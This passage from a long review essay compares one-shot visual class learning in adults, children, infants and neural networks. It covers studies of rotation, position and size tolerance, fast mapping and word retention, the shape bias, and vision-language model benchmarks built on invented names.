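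Turning the second object by an average of 57° raised the error rate by 3.3 percentage points for nonaccidental differences and by 46.2 points, to 59.5%, for metric differences. An error here means answering "same" to two different objects. Someone who can't see a difference would reasonably answer "same", so an error rate above 50% doesn't mean that people did worse than chance overall. These figures come from ten people and six objects, but a comparison between separate groups gave a very similar result.

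Another 40 people did a version that mixed rotated and unrotated pairs. They missed more than half of the metric differences even when the object hadn't turned, so the two kinds of difference were no longer equally easy to detect in unrotated pairs. Rotation still had little effect on how well people detected nonaccidental differences.

The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests. Bent wires are all made of the same kind of part, so people have to tell them apart by lengths and angles, which look different after a rotation. Biederman and Bar used objects that could differ by a curve, and chose rotations that kept the parts identifiable. How much a rotation impairs recognition depends on what a person has to tell apart and on whether the distinguishing feature stays in sight. The objects' shape matters too. Bülthoff and colleagues report that in earlier work, people's accuracy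 on one set of wires fell to chance after a turn of about 40°, but rose dramatically when other researchers filled in the same wires with a smooth clay surface.

Some disagreement remained about whether distinctive parts completely prevent the loss of speed and accuracy. *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* reported experiments that met all of Biederman and Gerhardstein's conditions, and people still became slower and less accurate as the rotation grew. Biederman (2001), in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, accepted that small losses often remain, but argued that many occurred because the distinctive part was hard to see in the pictures.

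Tests of one-shot learning therefore need carefully chosen wrong answers. A person who has seen one forked dax will probably recognise it from a new angle if the alternatives are spoons, but may fail if they are forks whose prongs meet at slightly different angles. Digital embryos may be more like the wire objects, because their lumps differ mostly in size and placement.

Prior knowledge can also let a learner infer views they never saw. *The importance of symmetry and virtual views in three-dimensional object recognition* points out that if an object has matching left and right halves, reflecting one view of it gives another. For example, flipping a picture taken from 30° to the left shows roughly what the object looks like from 30° to the right. The learner has to assume that the object is symmetrical, which is a good guess for an animal but a poor one for a bent wire.

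### One picture and nine kinds of change

In the second of their two experiments, Lee and DiCarlo tested each kind of change separately. They recruited 170 people online and used 64 new objects in 32 pairs. For each pair, people first spent ten trials learning which key went with which object, from a single picture of each on a plain grey background. They then had ten more trials, eight of them with altered versions of the two pictures.

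There were nine kinds of alteration, each at four strengths. The main experiment had also used five of them: shifts of position, new backgrounds, changes of size, rotation within the picture and rotation in depth. The other four were blur, random noise, changes of contrast and removal of some of the object's pixels.

People recognised new objects nearly perfectly after changes in position, background, contrast and rotation within the picture, at every strength tested. Their accuracy depended on the strength of the change when it was in size, rotation in depth or blur.

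The researchers corrected the scores for lapses of attention and memory, so "nearly perfect" means that people recognised the altered pictures about as well as the originals. Two of the last ten trials showed the original pictures again. If people got 95% of those right, the researchers would assume that they were guessing on 10% of all trials, since half of the guesses would be correct. A raw score of 95% on altered pictures would then become 100%, and 86% would become 90%.

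The experiment was also a little easier than a strict one-shot test, because people saw each training picture five times, for about a second in total, and continued to get feedback during the test. By the last trial, they could have learned from several altered pictures. The reported scores are averages over the whole test, so they don't show how people did on the first altered picture.

The range of changes matters too. The largest shift was 96 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide. The picture covered about 6° of the visual field, so the object moved by little more than 2°, slightly more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. The size changes were much larger. At the smallest setting, the object shrank to an eighth of its original size, or around 20 pixels across. People may have done worse there because they could see less of the object, rather than because they failed to allow for the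 change in size.

Lee and DiCarlo tested their models, which add a simple classifier to a fixed network, with the same procedure. The best 1% predicted human accuracy with a typical error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a perfect model. The models that best matched people in the main experiment were all less accurate than people when the object changed in size or the picture had blur, noise or missing pixels.

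Three of the four changes that the researchers list as examples of this shortfall damage the picture without changing the object. Rotation in depth isn't on the list, even though people found it hard. Part of the human advantage after one picture may therefore come from seeing shapes in poor images, which people practise all their lives in fog, dim light and peripheral vision. The networks had learned mostly from clear photographs. More practice on damaged images might close much of this gap without making a network better at learning new objects.

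### Letters at ten times the size

In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) gave people much less time to look. Participants who couldn't read Korean saw a Korean letter for 33 milliseconds. Two seconds later they saw either the same letter or a similar one, again for 33 milliseconds, and said whether the two matched. Each letter appeared too briefly for anyone to move their eyes to it, so the researchers could control where in the visual field it fell.

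Ten people did the size experiments, in which both letters appeared at the centre of gaze. When one letter was 0.5° across and the other was 2°, average accuracy stayed above 85%. When the larger letter was 5° across, ten times the size of the smaller one, accuracy stayed above 83%. Neither result differed reliably from accuracy on trials where both letters were small.

That is wide tolerance after a single glimpse, but the experiment could have missed a modest drop in accuracy. The researchers divided 27 pairs of letters among three conditions, so each person gave only about nine answers per condition. With 90 answers per condition across all participants, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 7 points.

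The result also helps explain why Lee and DiCarlo's participants did worse with small objects. Even the smallest Korean letter was sharp, black on white and easy to see at the centre of gaze. Three people who could read Korean averaged above 92% in every size condition. Size itself seems to have little effect on recognition as long as the details remain visible.

When people saw the first letter at the centre of gaze and the second off to one side, however, their accuracy fell with distance from the centre. Large letters, 2° across, remained easy to recognise 7° away. For letters half a degree across, accuracy dropped significantly after a shift of only 1°. People did worse still when the first letter appeared off to the side and the second at the centre. Han and colleagues concluded that people have a limited ability to recognise new objects after a change of position.

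### Was it the shift or the corner of the eye?

Vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze and gets coarser towards the edges, so a letter moved from the centre to 7° away also becomes harder to see. Lower accuracy could come from the change in position or from the poorer view.

Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, used other conditions from the same experiment to separate the effect of moving a letter from the effect of it being hard to see. In some trials, both letters appeared at the same spot off to one side. In others, the second letter appeared equally far out on the opposite side. The letters were equally hard to see in both cases, but the position changed only in the second. Accuracy was similar, even for large letters that moved 14° from one side to the other.

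Han and colleagues had rejected this explanation because Korean readers could identify the letters at most of the same positions. But Korean readers have had years of practice with letters at the edge of their gaze, and a reader who knows an alphabet can recognise a letter from a few blurred strokes. Someone who has seen the letter once lacks that experience. The comparison between opposite sides is therefore better evidence about tolerance of position. The original curves are still useful in practice, because they show how well a person will recognise a small new object without looking straight at it.

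People may also have done worse when the first letter was off to the side because they had to remember a blurred, unfamiliar shape for two seconds. That would be a limit on memory rather than an effect of position.

The largest shifts in position come from *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020). The researchers taught 70 people to sort 24 unfamiliar 3D objects into two groups, A and B. Each object in group A had a counterpart in group B with similar parts arranged differently, so people couldn't rely on a single distinctive part. Whenever an eye tracker detected that someone had looked away from the centre of the screen, a meaningless pattern replaced the object.

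In one experiment, ten people learned all the objects 9° to one side of their centre of gaze. When the objects were then flashed for a tenth of a second, people were 88% accurate at the centre and 84% accurate on the opposite side, 18° from where they had learned them. Guessing would have given 50%. In another experiment, people learned half of the objects on each side, and were 97% accurate where they had learned an object and 89% accurate on the opposite side. Both positions were equally far from the centre, so poorer vision at the edges can't explain the 8-point difference. People seem to recognise a new object nearly as well in a new position as where they learned it.

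The objects were reasonably unfamiliar. Twenty other people rated how much each one resembled something they knew, and the average rating was 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. People sorted the more familiar-looking objects somewhat more accurately overall, but at 18° they still got nearly 90% right on the five that looked least familiar.

People in these experiments practised until they got 24 answers in a row right, so the learning was not one-shot. Another 17 people didn't manage this within 90 minutes. The researchers also assigned the objects to the two groups at random, so nobody could infer what a new member of group A would look like. The results show how well people recognise particular objects in new places once they know them thoroughly.

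The table shows how differently the three studies tested position. Degrees are degrees of the visual field.

| | Lee and DiCarlo | Han and colleagues | Blything and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | About 3° | 0.5° to 2° | 5° |
| Largest shift | About 2° | 7° from the centre, or 14° from side to side | 18° from side to side |
| Furthest from the centre of gaze | About 2° | 7° | 9° |
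| Viewing before the test | Five glimpses of 0.2 seconds | One glimpse of 0.033 seconds | Practice until 24 answers in a row were right |
| Effect of the shift | Almost none | Large for small letters away from the centre | A loss of up to 8 points between equally distant positions |

The results are mostly compatible once these differences are taken into account. People lose little accuracy when a new object moves, if it is large enough to see clearly in its new position. None of the studies isolates accuracy for a large, clearly visible object after one unhurried look, as when someone has just been shown a dax.

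### Where the tolerance comes from

People may recognise a new object in a new place because their visual system is built to ignore position, or because it learned to do so from other objects. Blything and colleagues showed that either mechanism can work in a neural network. They trained VGG-16 on the same 24 objects in one place and tested it elsewhere. Without earlier training, its accuracy dropped sharply outside the area where it had trained. When it had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, it still scored about 85% after the largest shifts. A version that averaged each feature over the whole picture had perfect accuracy at every position, with or without earlier training.

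Adults have seen many other things in every part of their visual field, so we can't tell from their scores how much of their tolerance of position is innate. But the network results show that this tolerance can come from a learner's prior knowledge rather than from the one picture of the new object.

Han and colleagues argued that learning from other objects is not enough to recognise a new object at a different size. An ordinary network trained on handwritten digits of many sizes was much less accurate than people on Korean letters that changed in size. A network that processed each image at several resolutions, using the same weights for each, did better. This shows that training on ten digits was too narrow for the ordinary network, but not that people need a built-in mechanism, because people have seen thousands of kinds of object look larger as they came closer. The ImageNet networks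 in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment had far more varied training and still fell short of people on size, which gives Han and colleagues' argument some support. However, very small objects lose detail, so low resolution may explain part of the shortfall.

### Matching shapes across views

Networks have improved most clearly at recognising objects rotated in depth. The evidence comes from *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (February 2026), which compared networks with more than 300 people on an odd-one-out task over about 25,000 trials. A typical trial showed two pictures of one object from different viewpoints and one picture of another object. The objects included chairs, cars, greebles and abstract shapes, and no one saw the same object in more than one trial.

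VGGT, the most accurate network, was trained to estimate the camera's position for each picture of a scene and the distance to each point. It also estimates how reliable its answer is for each point. These reliability estimates tend to be higher when two pictures show the same object, because the points in one have counterparts in the other. Without training the network further, the researchers compared the pictures two at a time and took the odd one out to be the picture whose pairings had the lowest estimated reliability.

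On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0%, people scored 78.9% and DINOv2 scored 28.5%. With three pictures to choose from, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct. The difference between VGGT and people wasn't statistically reliable. Judging from the reported test, VGGT could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point worse than people to 9 points better, so "human-level" is a fair description of its average accuracy.

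Trials that were harder for the network also tended to be harder for people. When the researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT separated the matching pair from the odd one out, human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least clear group to 92.5% in the clearest. People also took longer on trials that the network could solve only in its later layers, with group averages ranging from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. People and the network may still solve the problem differently, because people can look back and forth between the pictures in that time, while VGGT processes them in a single pass and with equal sharpness across each picture.

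The two networks performed differently even though VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage. DINOv2's output must therefore already contain, in some form, the information needed to match the views. VGGT adds a way of comparing the pictures with each other, whereas for DINOv2 the researchers only measured how similar its separate representations were. As with the known classes in Rule and Riesenhuber's experiment, a learner may have the right information but not in a form that a simple comparison can use.

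Seeing a shape from several sides is valuable for one-shot learning, but it is only part of the task. All three pictures stayed on the screen, so neither people nor the network had to remember an example. The matching pictures also showed exactly the same object, so the study didn't test whether people or the network could group different members of a class. Someone learning what an armchair is should group two different armchairs together and leave out a lamp, even though few points on one armchair have an exact counterpart on the other. An experimenter could test this with digital embryos by showing one Lauz, removing it, and then asking people and networks to choose between a different Lauz and a Puns, both seen from a new angle.

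## New classes in infancy and childhood, and memory after a delay

Adults have spent decades looking at objects, so it is hard to tell how much of their success with a new one comes from the example. Young children have less experience. *Perception of an object’s global shape is best described by a model*, the infant study mentioned earlier, cites estimates that about ten common objects dominate what babies see between the ages of 6 and 12 months, and that babies of this age understand about seven words. But even newborns can tell simple flat shapes apart and recognise a shape from a new angle.

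Once children can follow a request, researchers usually teach them a new name and test how they use it. A child may pick the right object at once but not remember what the name meant five minutes later, so experimenters have to measure choosing and remembering separately.

### One hearing of a new word

The term "fast mapping" comes from the chromium tray experiment mentioned earlier. *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978) describes how a nursery teacher asked for the tray during an ordinary activity, such as setting out snacks. A three-year-old could fetch the olive-green tray without noticing the new word, just by avoiding the other colour.

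Seven to ten days later, a different adult showed the child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. The researchers counted 9 of the 19 children (47%) as correct. But 35% of 20 children who had never heard the word also got it right, and the difference was too small to be reliable. Random guessing would succeed 11% of the time. The untaught children probably did better than chance because olive looked odd and they had no name for it, much as people who had studied no dot patterns could still sort them.

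Xu and Tenenbaum's figure, given earlier, that about half the children remembered the word after several weeks is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Some children had still learned something. One called olive "crum". Eight children understood a separate test of whether various words named colours, and four of them accepted "chromium" but rejected "tearval", a word they had not heard before.

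Ten weeks after the first lesson, the children heard "chromium" in two more requests, and about a week later they scored 63%. By then, only one child had learned to say the word, pick out the colour and identify "chromium" as a colour word. Eight showed no sign of learning, and two treated "chromium" as another word for green. Carey and Bartlett concluded that a child's quick first guess captures only a small part of a word's meaning, and that the rest takes much longer to learn.

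### The shape bias

A child who has learned that one object is a dax must still decide which other objects are daxes. In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that children tend to decide by shape, a pattern known as the shape bias.

In a typical trial, an adult shows the child an unfamiliar object and says, "This is a dax." The adult then brings out other unfamiliar objects, such as one with the dax's shape but a different colour and texture, and one with the dax's colour or texture but a different shape. In some experiments the child picks one object, while in others the adult asks about each object in turn, so the child can accept several or none.

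Children might choose the matching shape just because it stands out. A review by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues describes a control for this, in which the adult shows the same objects without naming them and asks which ones are alike. If children rely on shape more when they hear a name, the bias must have something to do with how they think names work.

*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* combined the results of 71 studies and found a clear overall bias, averaging a little over half a standard deviation. About 95% of the variation between results was not due to sampling error. The bias didn't reliably change with age between about one and six and a half. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published. Most of the evidence came from English-speaking children, so the analysis provides little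 evidence about differences between languages.

Children may learn the shape bias from the objects and names around them. In a 2002 study, Larissa Samuelson had 17-month-olds play repeatedly over seven weeks with unfamiliar objects while hearing their names, and objects with the same name had similar shapes. Unlike untrained children, these children later applied other new names to objects of similar shape, and their parents reported that they were learning more names for objects in everyday life. More recently, researchers found a weaker shape bias among Tsimane' speakers in Bolivia than among English speakers from an industrialised country, who have more experience of manufactured objects.

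If the bias is at least partly learned, a two-year-old who finds a second dax after seeing one has still learned the new class from one example, but has also used what they learned from cups, balls and spoons about which features are likely to matter.

### Choosing the right object and remembering its name

When an adult puts a cup, a toy car and an unfamiliar gadget in front of a two-year-old and asks for the "koba", most children hand over the gadget. Psychologists call this the mutual exclusivity response. Children seem to assume that the koba can't be the cup or the car because those already have names. The child has to know the words "cup" and "car" but doesn't have to remember anything about the koba.

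Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested whether two-year-olds remember names they have worked out in this way. Each child heard eight new names and took a memory test only five minutes later. The researchers controlled how familiar the objects in the test were, so children couldn't succeed by picking the one they knew best or least. Across four experiments, the children were excellent at choosing the right object but very poor at remembering the names.

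In a 1997 study with very different results, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom showed three- and four-year-olds and adults four familiar objects and six unfamiliar ones. In one condition, the experimenter called one of the unfamiliar objects a "koba". A month later, children and adults could still pick it out. They also remembered which object the experimenter had described as a gift from an uncle. But children who had seen a sticker placed on an object did no better than chance at remembering which object it was after a month.

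Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, point to the number of words as a difference between the two studies. A child who has heard one name may only need to remember which object the adult talked about, but a child who has heard eight has to remember which name went with which object. Markson and Bloom's participants were also older and didn't have to solve a series of naming puzzles.

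In a later experiment, reported in *The effect of the number of labeled objects on novel referent selection*, 70 children aged three to six saw four unfamiliar objects and heard names for either two or all four. They did worse after a week than immediately, and worse overall with four names. Guessing may explain some of the difference between two and four names. A child who remembers which objects had names, but not which name went with which object, has a 50% chance of being right with two names and a 25% chance with four.

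In *Young children retain fast mapped object labels better than shape, color, and texture words*, Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015) tested 354 three- and four-year-olds with one new word each. Every child heard "koba" once, in a request for one of three unfamiliar items, and had to find the koba again after either five minutes or about a week. The word named an object for some children and referred to a colour, a flat shape or a texture for others. The scores below include only children who chose correctly the first time. Guessing among the three unfamiliar items would give 33%.

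| What "koba" meant | After five minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| An object | 71% | 58% |
| A colour | 60% | 37% |
| A flat shape | 76% | 36% |
| A texture | 49% | 36% |

After a week, only the children who had learned an object's name did reliably better than guessing. If each child either remembered the name or guessed, about 57% remembered it after five minutes and 37% after a week. The drop wasn't statistically reliable, but with only about 40 children in each group, the true drop in the score could be anything from zero to about 34 percentage points. The result for colour words fits the weak first result for "chromium".

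Other researchers have found faster forgetting. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast Mapping Across Time*, tested 216 children and 54 adults immediately, after a week and after a month, and found that both age groups forgot new words rapidly. Holland and colleagues report that the three-year-olds and adults in that study did well at first but showed no lasting memory of the names. Small differences in procedure seem to affect retention a lot. *Mine, Mine, Mine*, a study of whether children remember names better for objects that belong to them, cites evidence that three-year-olds can remember new words for up to a week if an adult repeats the name or draws attention to the object. It also cites a study in which two-year-olds remembered four new names when an adult explicitly named each object after the child had chosen it.

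The most recent summary of this research, Mather and Lindsay's *How Well Do Children Remember Fast-Mapped Words* (2025), combined studies of children who had worked out new names by mutual exclusivity. The effect was large for choosing the right object but smaller for remembering its name after a single choice. The memory effect became much smaller still when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It therefore seems that a three- or four-year-old can sometimes remember one object's name for weeks, but that choosing correctly is a poor sign that a child will remember.

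Even the successful studies are weak evidence of memory for a class. Markson and Bloom and Holland and colleagues showed people the same objects again after the delay, so a child could succeed by remembering a single object. A better test would be to teach a child that one object is a koba, wait a week, and then show a koba of a different colour and size. The child would have to pick it out from several other named objects, so that remembering which one had a name wouldn't be enough.

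### What looking time can show

Researchers can test babies, who can't answer questions, by timing how long they look at things. Babies tend to look less and less at something they keep seeing, and longer at something that seems new. Ayzenberg and Lourenco used this method to test 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months. Each baby sat on a caregiver's lap and watched videos of one unfamiliar object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. A video ended when the baby looked away for two seconds, or after a minute. The researchers repeated the video until the baby's average looking time over four videos had fallen below half of what it was at the start, with a limit of 24 videos.

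They then alternated between two new objects. One had the same shape skeleton as the first object, but its parts had a different surface form, for instance bulging where the first object's parts tapered. The second differed in both skeleton and surface form. If the baby looked longer at the second, the object with the familiar skeleton presumably seemed less new.

In the first experiment, 25 of 34 babies looked longer at the object with the different skeleton. In the second, the researchers changed the skeleton only by sliding one part halfway down the central segment, so a rough description like "two parts on either side of a third" still fitted. Even so, 33 of 48 babies looked longer at the changed skeleton. About half would do so by chance.

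The babies also noticed the change in surface. In the first experiment, 16 babies saw the same-skeleton object first, and 14 of them looked at it for longer than they had looked at the last video of the original. But they lost interest in it sooner.

To compare the babies with computer models, the researchers gave each model a version of the same test. They fed its output into an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The autoencoder's error falls as one object is repeated, as a baby's looking time does, and rises again for an object that the model represents differently. A model that calculated shape skeletons matched the babies best. Both it and the babies did better than a pixel comparison and better than four image networks, one of which was trained on videos from cameras worn on infants' heads. In the second experiment, none of the four networks did better than chance.

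The networks did process the objects. When the researchers tested them on matching surfaces instead of skeletons, three of the four beat chance on the first set of objects and all four did on the second, so they were sensitive to details that mattered less to the babies. But all four networks are old by current standards. The objects were also moving, and a model that only tracked motion did not differ reliably from the babies in either experiment, so the babies might have responded partly to how the parts moved.

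Simple visual similarity could also explain the result. In the reviews published with the study, one reviewer compared screenshots and found that objects with the same skeleton usually had more similar pixels too. Ayzenberg and Lourenco replied that the babies had done better than the pixel model, and that on the first test video the babies had looked about equally long at both kinds of new object. In the second experiment, however, those first looks averaged 6.9 seconds for the same skeleton and 10.8 seconds for the different one. The difference wasn't statistically reliable, but so few babies saw each object first that this is weak evidence that the two objects seemed equally new.

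The reviews also illustrate the problem of distinguishing learning from judging resemblance. If babies got used to a light grey patch, they would probably look longer at a dark grey patch than at another light one, but this would not show that they had learned the class of light greys. The researchers changed the study's original title, which described it as showing "one-shot categorization". The experiment is good evidence that babies are sensitive to overall shape before they know many words, and this sensitivity could help them learn classes later.

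### Children and a small network

Older children can say which objects belong to a class, so researchers can compare them with networks more directly. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught six invented classes, with names such as "modi" and "zorg", to 24 children aged five to seven. The members of each class shared a shape, a size or a surface pattern such as stripes.

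For each class, the children saw six pairs of pictures on a video call, each for six seconds. The experimenter said either that both objects were modis or that only one was for one, three or all six of the pairs, and just said "Look at these!" for the rest. The children then picked out the modis from 12 new pictures, half of which belonged to the class.

Qiu and Leong also varied how easy the objects were to compare. In the clear version, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that mattered, and two modis had different colours. In the unclear version, a modi and a non-modi differed in other ways as well, and two modis had the same colour. A child who saw two red striped modis could reasonably think that modis were red things. The table gives the percentage correct with one, three and six labelled pairs.

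| Feature and version | Children: 1, 3, 6 labelled pairs | Network: 1, 3, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, clear | 100, 96, 96 | 53, 69, 80 |
| Pattern, clear | 100, 94, 100 | 68, 87, 90 |
| Size, clear | 69, 88, 100 | 91, 90, 90 |
| Shape, unclear | 79, 94, 90 | 60, 53, 60 |
| Pattern, unclear | 81, 73, 82 | 72, 98, 93 |
| Size, unclear | 56, 62, 48 | 100, 100, 100 |

The children did best on shape and pattern, while the network, a fairly small 18-layer image network called ResNet-18, did best on size. The paper doesn't state whether the network was pretrained, but it lists pretraining as future work, which suggests that the network was trained from scratch. If so, its poor score on shape reflects a lack of experience as much as its design. The children had at least five years of experience with shapes, and probably knew words for stripes and dots.

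Although the pictures were matched, the training also differed. The network went through its training material 200 times, and the researchers told it whether the objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same class, whereas the children saw each pair once and weren't told. The scores may also measure different things. According to the paper, the children's score was the number of class members they identified out of six, while the network's score also counted whether it rejected objects outside the class. By that description, a child who called every picture a modi would score 100%, and a network that did the same would score 50%.

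Each child learned each class with only one of the three amounts of labelling, so each of the children's scores in the table comes from about eight children. The drop from 62% to 48% on unclear size classes could easily be chance. Across all classes, six labelled pairs raised the children's accuracy by an estimated 5 percentage points over one pair, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 3-point loss to a 13-point gain. Children who scored 100% after one labelled pair also had no room to improve.

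The study supports the narrower conclusion that different features were easy for these children and this network. The difference between shape and size is large enough to hold despite most of the problems with the scores. But the study doesn't show that children need fewer examples than networks in general, and a pretrained network might well have done much better on shape.

### How many views come before one example

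Counting examples also leaves out how often a child has looked at each one. In a diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis found that most of her one-year-old son's exposure to "ducks" came from three objects: a realistic toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. He saw these few, unusual examples repeatedly.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants' everyday experience*, used head-mounted cameras to measure how often 14 babies aged 7 to 11 months saw the same objects. They took one frame every five seconds from recordings of 87 mealtimes and identified every cup, spoon, bowl, bottle, chair, table, door and window. On average, the object a baby saw most often in a class accounted for 48% of that baby's sightings of the class, and the top three accounted for 78%. For tables, the top three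 accounted for 96%.

The same cup could look very different from moment to moment if it was upside down, partly hidden or reflecting the colour of a nearby screen. Some pairs of pictures of one cup were less alike than pictures of two different cups. A baby who has seen only three cups may therefore have had a lot of practice at ignoring changes of view, lighting and background. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that learning how one cup's appearance changes may also help a baby recognise another cup.

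They tested part of this idea by training three kinds of network from scratch. Some training sets contained many views of a few objects and fewer views of the rest, as in the babies' recordings. Other sets divided the same number of pictures evenly among the objects. Networks trained on the uneven sets recognized new objects better in every comparison, but by only about 4 percentage points on average. The networks learned from clear class labels, which babies rarely get, and nobody has yet tested whether the same mixture of views helps babies learn a new class.

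The amount of experience is easier to estimate. Babies of this age are around food or dishes about five times a day, and the recorded mealtimes lasted 11 minutes on average, which comes to nearly an hour a day, or about 170 hours over six months. A one-year-old who recognises an unfamiliar cup may have learned from many thousands of views of only a handful of cups. Even the babies in Ayzenberg and Lourenco's experiment who got used to a single object watched repeated videos of it turning through a range of angles.

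## How vision-language models learn new visual classes from examples in the prompt

Before a vision-language model is given its first example of a new class, it has already been trained on a great deal of data, mostly pictures and text from the web. A one-year-old also has extensive experience to draw on, but it comes from seeing things like a few cups from thousands of angles.

In 2023, vision-language models were far behind people at learning words from a few pictures. In *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), people and models saw six computer-generated scenes with invented words, then chose which of five words or phrases fitted a seventh scene. People were right 73.7% of the time and the best vision-language model 41.0%, where chance was 20%. The model had trained on 27,000 problems of the same kind. Most of the words named things like colours, numbers and spatial relations, so the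 test is weak evidence about object classes. The model was also very small by current standards.

### Extending a new name to altered objects

Tür and colleagues tested how far newer models would extend an invented name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. Their Novel Visual References Dataset has 90 objects: 30 familiar things, 30 combinations such as the boar-toaster, and 30 meant to resemble nothing real. They made the last group by giving an image generator combinations of instructions about outline, material, structure, surface and colour.

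They then altered the objects in 11 ways. Some changes, such as noise or a shift in colour, did not change the object's structure, while others added or removed parts or deformed the whole shape. Each step altered the result of the previous one, for up to 20 steps, so an animal might lose its legs, then its ears, and end up as little more than a torso. This produced 19,176 pictures.

The models used invented names most for the objects that resembled nothing real. One explanation is that these objects have no familiar name for the model to use instead. But a model could also choose the new name without recognising the object. The other four pictures in the prompt had their own one-word captions, so if the last picture showed something with no ordinary name, the model could pick the invented word by elimination. A two-year-old who hands over the gadget when asked for the "koba" may also be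 choosing by elimination.

For the three models with public weights, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the invented name. They chose names that the models split into three pieces, and averaged the log probability of the pieces. This average fell as the changes accumulated, even for models whose written answers stayed much the same, so a model can be sensitive to a change that doesn't affect which word it writes.

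A second task compared five models directly with people. Thirty people each saw 80 pairs of pictures, with the original object on the left and an altered version on the right, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that both could have the new name. Three people rated each pair, for a total of 2,400 judgements. The models answered the same question.

People and models ranked the changes similarly. Across 56 combinations of the kind and amount of change, the rank correlation between people's average ratings and each model's ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. Removing or adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings a lot, while changes of colour and background mattered much less. This fits the shape bias found in children.

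However, a model's ratings can have a high rank correlation with people's ratings and still differ greatly from them. Suppose people rate four increasingly damaged objects 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a model rates them 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5. The rank correlation is perfect, but the model accepts all four objects and people reject the last two. The actual ratings differed in this way after ten rounds of deforming the shape or removing parts, when people's average rating was below 3 and most models' averages were still between 4 and 6.

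People also rated altered versions of the fully novel objects lower than altered versions of familiar things, by about two points at the last step, whereas the models rated the two groups similarly. Tür and colleagues connect this with the theory that people think of familiar kinds as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A simpler possibility is that people know how dogs vary but not how a new class varies. They know that a dog missing a leg is still a dog, but an unfamiliar object missing a prong might be something else.

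There is no correct answer to how much damage an object can take and still be a blomwich, so people's ratings are a standard only in the sense that a model should use words as people do. The researchers also checked 100 of the structural and stylistic changes in the pictures and found that 18 had gone wrong, for instance because the generator had removed one part and added another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, had helped decide whether each step was a visible change in the right direction, which may have made its ratings look more sensible than they would have on pictures it had not helped check.

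### Pairs of unrelated objects

A model that accepts badly damaged objects may have a broad idea of the class, or it may just tend to agree. Tür and colleagues tested for this tendency by showing one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of pictures of entirely different objects, so it should have disagreed every time. Its most common rating was 3 ("somewhat disagree"), but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6, which indicates agreement.

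People had a similar check. Each participant saw five pairs of unrelated pictures as attention checks, either among their 80 pairs or in addition to them, and everyone disagreed with all five.

A rating of 6 from Qwen2-VL is therefore weak evidence that it puts two objects in the same class. Most of these 6s occurred when the second picture showed a fully novel object, so the model seems especially likely to accept a new name for something it has no word for. This also makes the naming results harder to interpret. It would help to add trials to that task with the blank beside an unrelated novel object, and count how often a model still fills in the invented name.

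The researchers tested the unrelated pairs on only one model, so the other four models' generous judgments may have different causes. All five models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The study is better evidence about how to test for agreement than about whether current models have this fault.

### Ruling out possible classes

An experimenter can also score a yes-or-no test so that a model gains nothing by always agreeing. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, did this in their Gavagai Benchmark by using balanced accuracy:

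balanced accuracy = ½ × (proportion of members accepted + proportion of non-members rejected)

A model that always outputs "yes" is right about every member and wrong about every non-member, so it scores 0.5. A model that always outputs "no" also scores 0.5, and one that guesses scores 0.5 on average.

The benchmark takes its name from the unknown word in Quine's puzzle. A model sees one member of a class and a few labelled non-members, then judges eight new pictures one at a time. In the first part, the pictures show animals that an image generator has given a new skin. The animals vary in shape (such as a cat or a camel), texture (such as wool or feathers) and pattern (such as tiger stripes).

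Suppose the member is a horse with snake scales and cow patches. One non-member is a squirrel with snake scales but different markings, and the other is a camel with cow patches but a different skin. The class could depend on any one of the horse's three features, any two of them or all three, which makes seven possibilities. The squirrel rules out "anything with snake scales", and the camel rules out "anything with cow patches". Five possibilities remain:

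- horses
- horses with snake scales
- horses with cow patches
- anything with both snake scales and cow patches
- horses with both snake scales and cow patches

If a single feature defines the class, that feature must be the horse shape, so a woolly horse with tiger stripes belongs. But if combinations of features are allowed, only the first of the five possibilities includes that horse, so a learner who considered all five equally likely would reject it. That learner would also reject the other seven test pictures, because none of them shares more than one feature with the original, and would score 0.5 despite making no logical error.

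When the instructions only labelled the pictures as positive or negative, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748. Both models must have been biased toward some of the remaining possibilities, perhaps simple rules or shape. When the instructions specified that exactly one of shape, texture and pattern mattered, the scores rose to 0.886 and 0.904.

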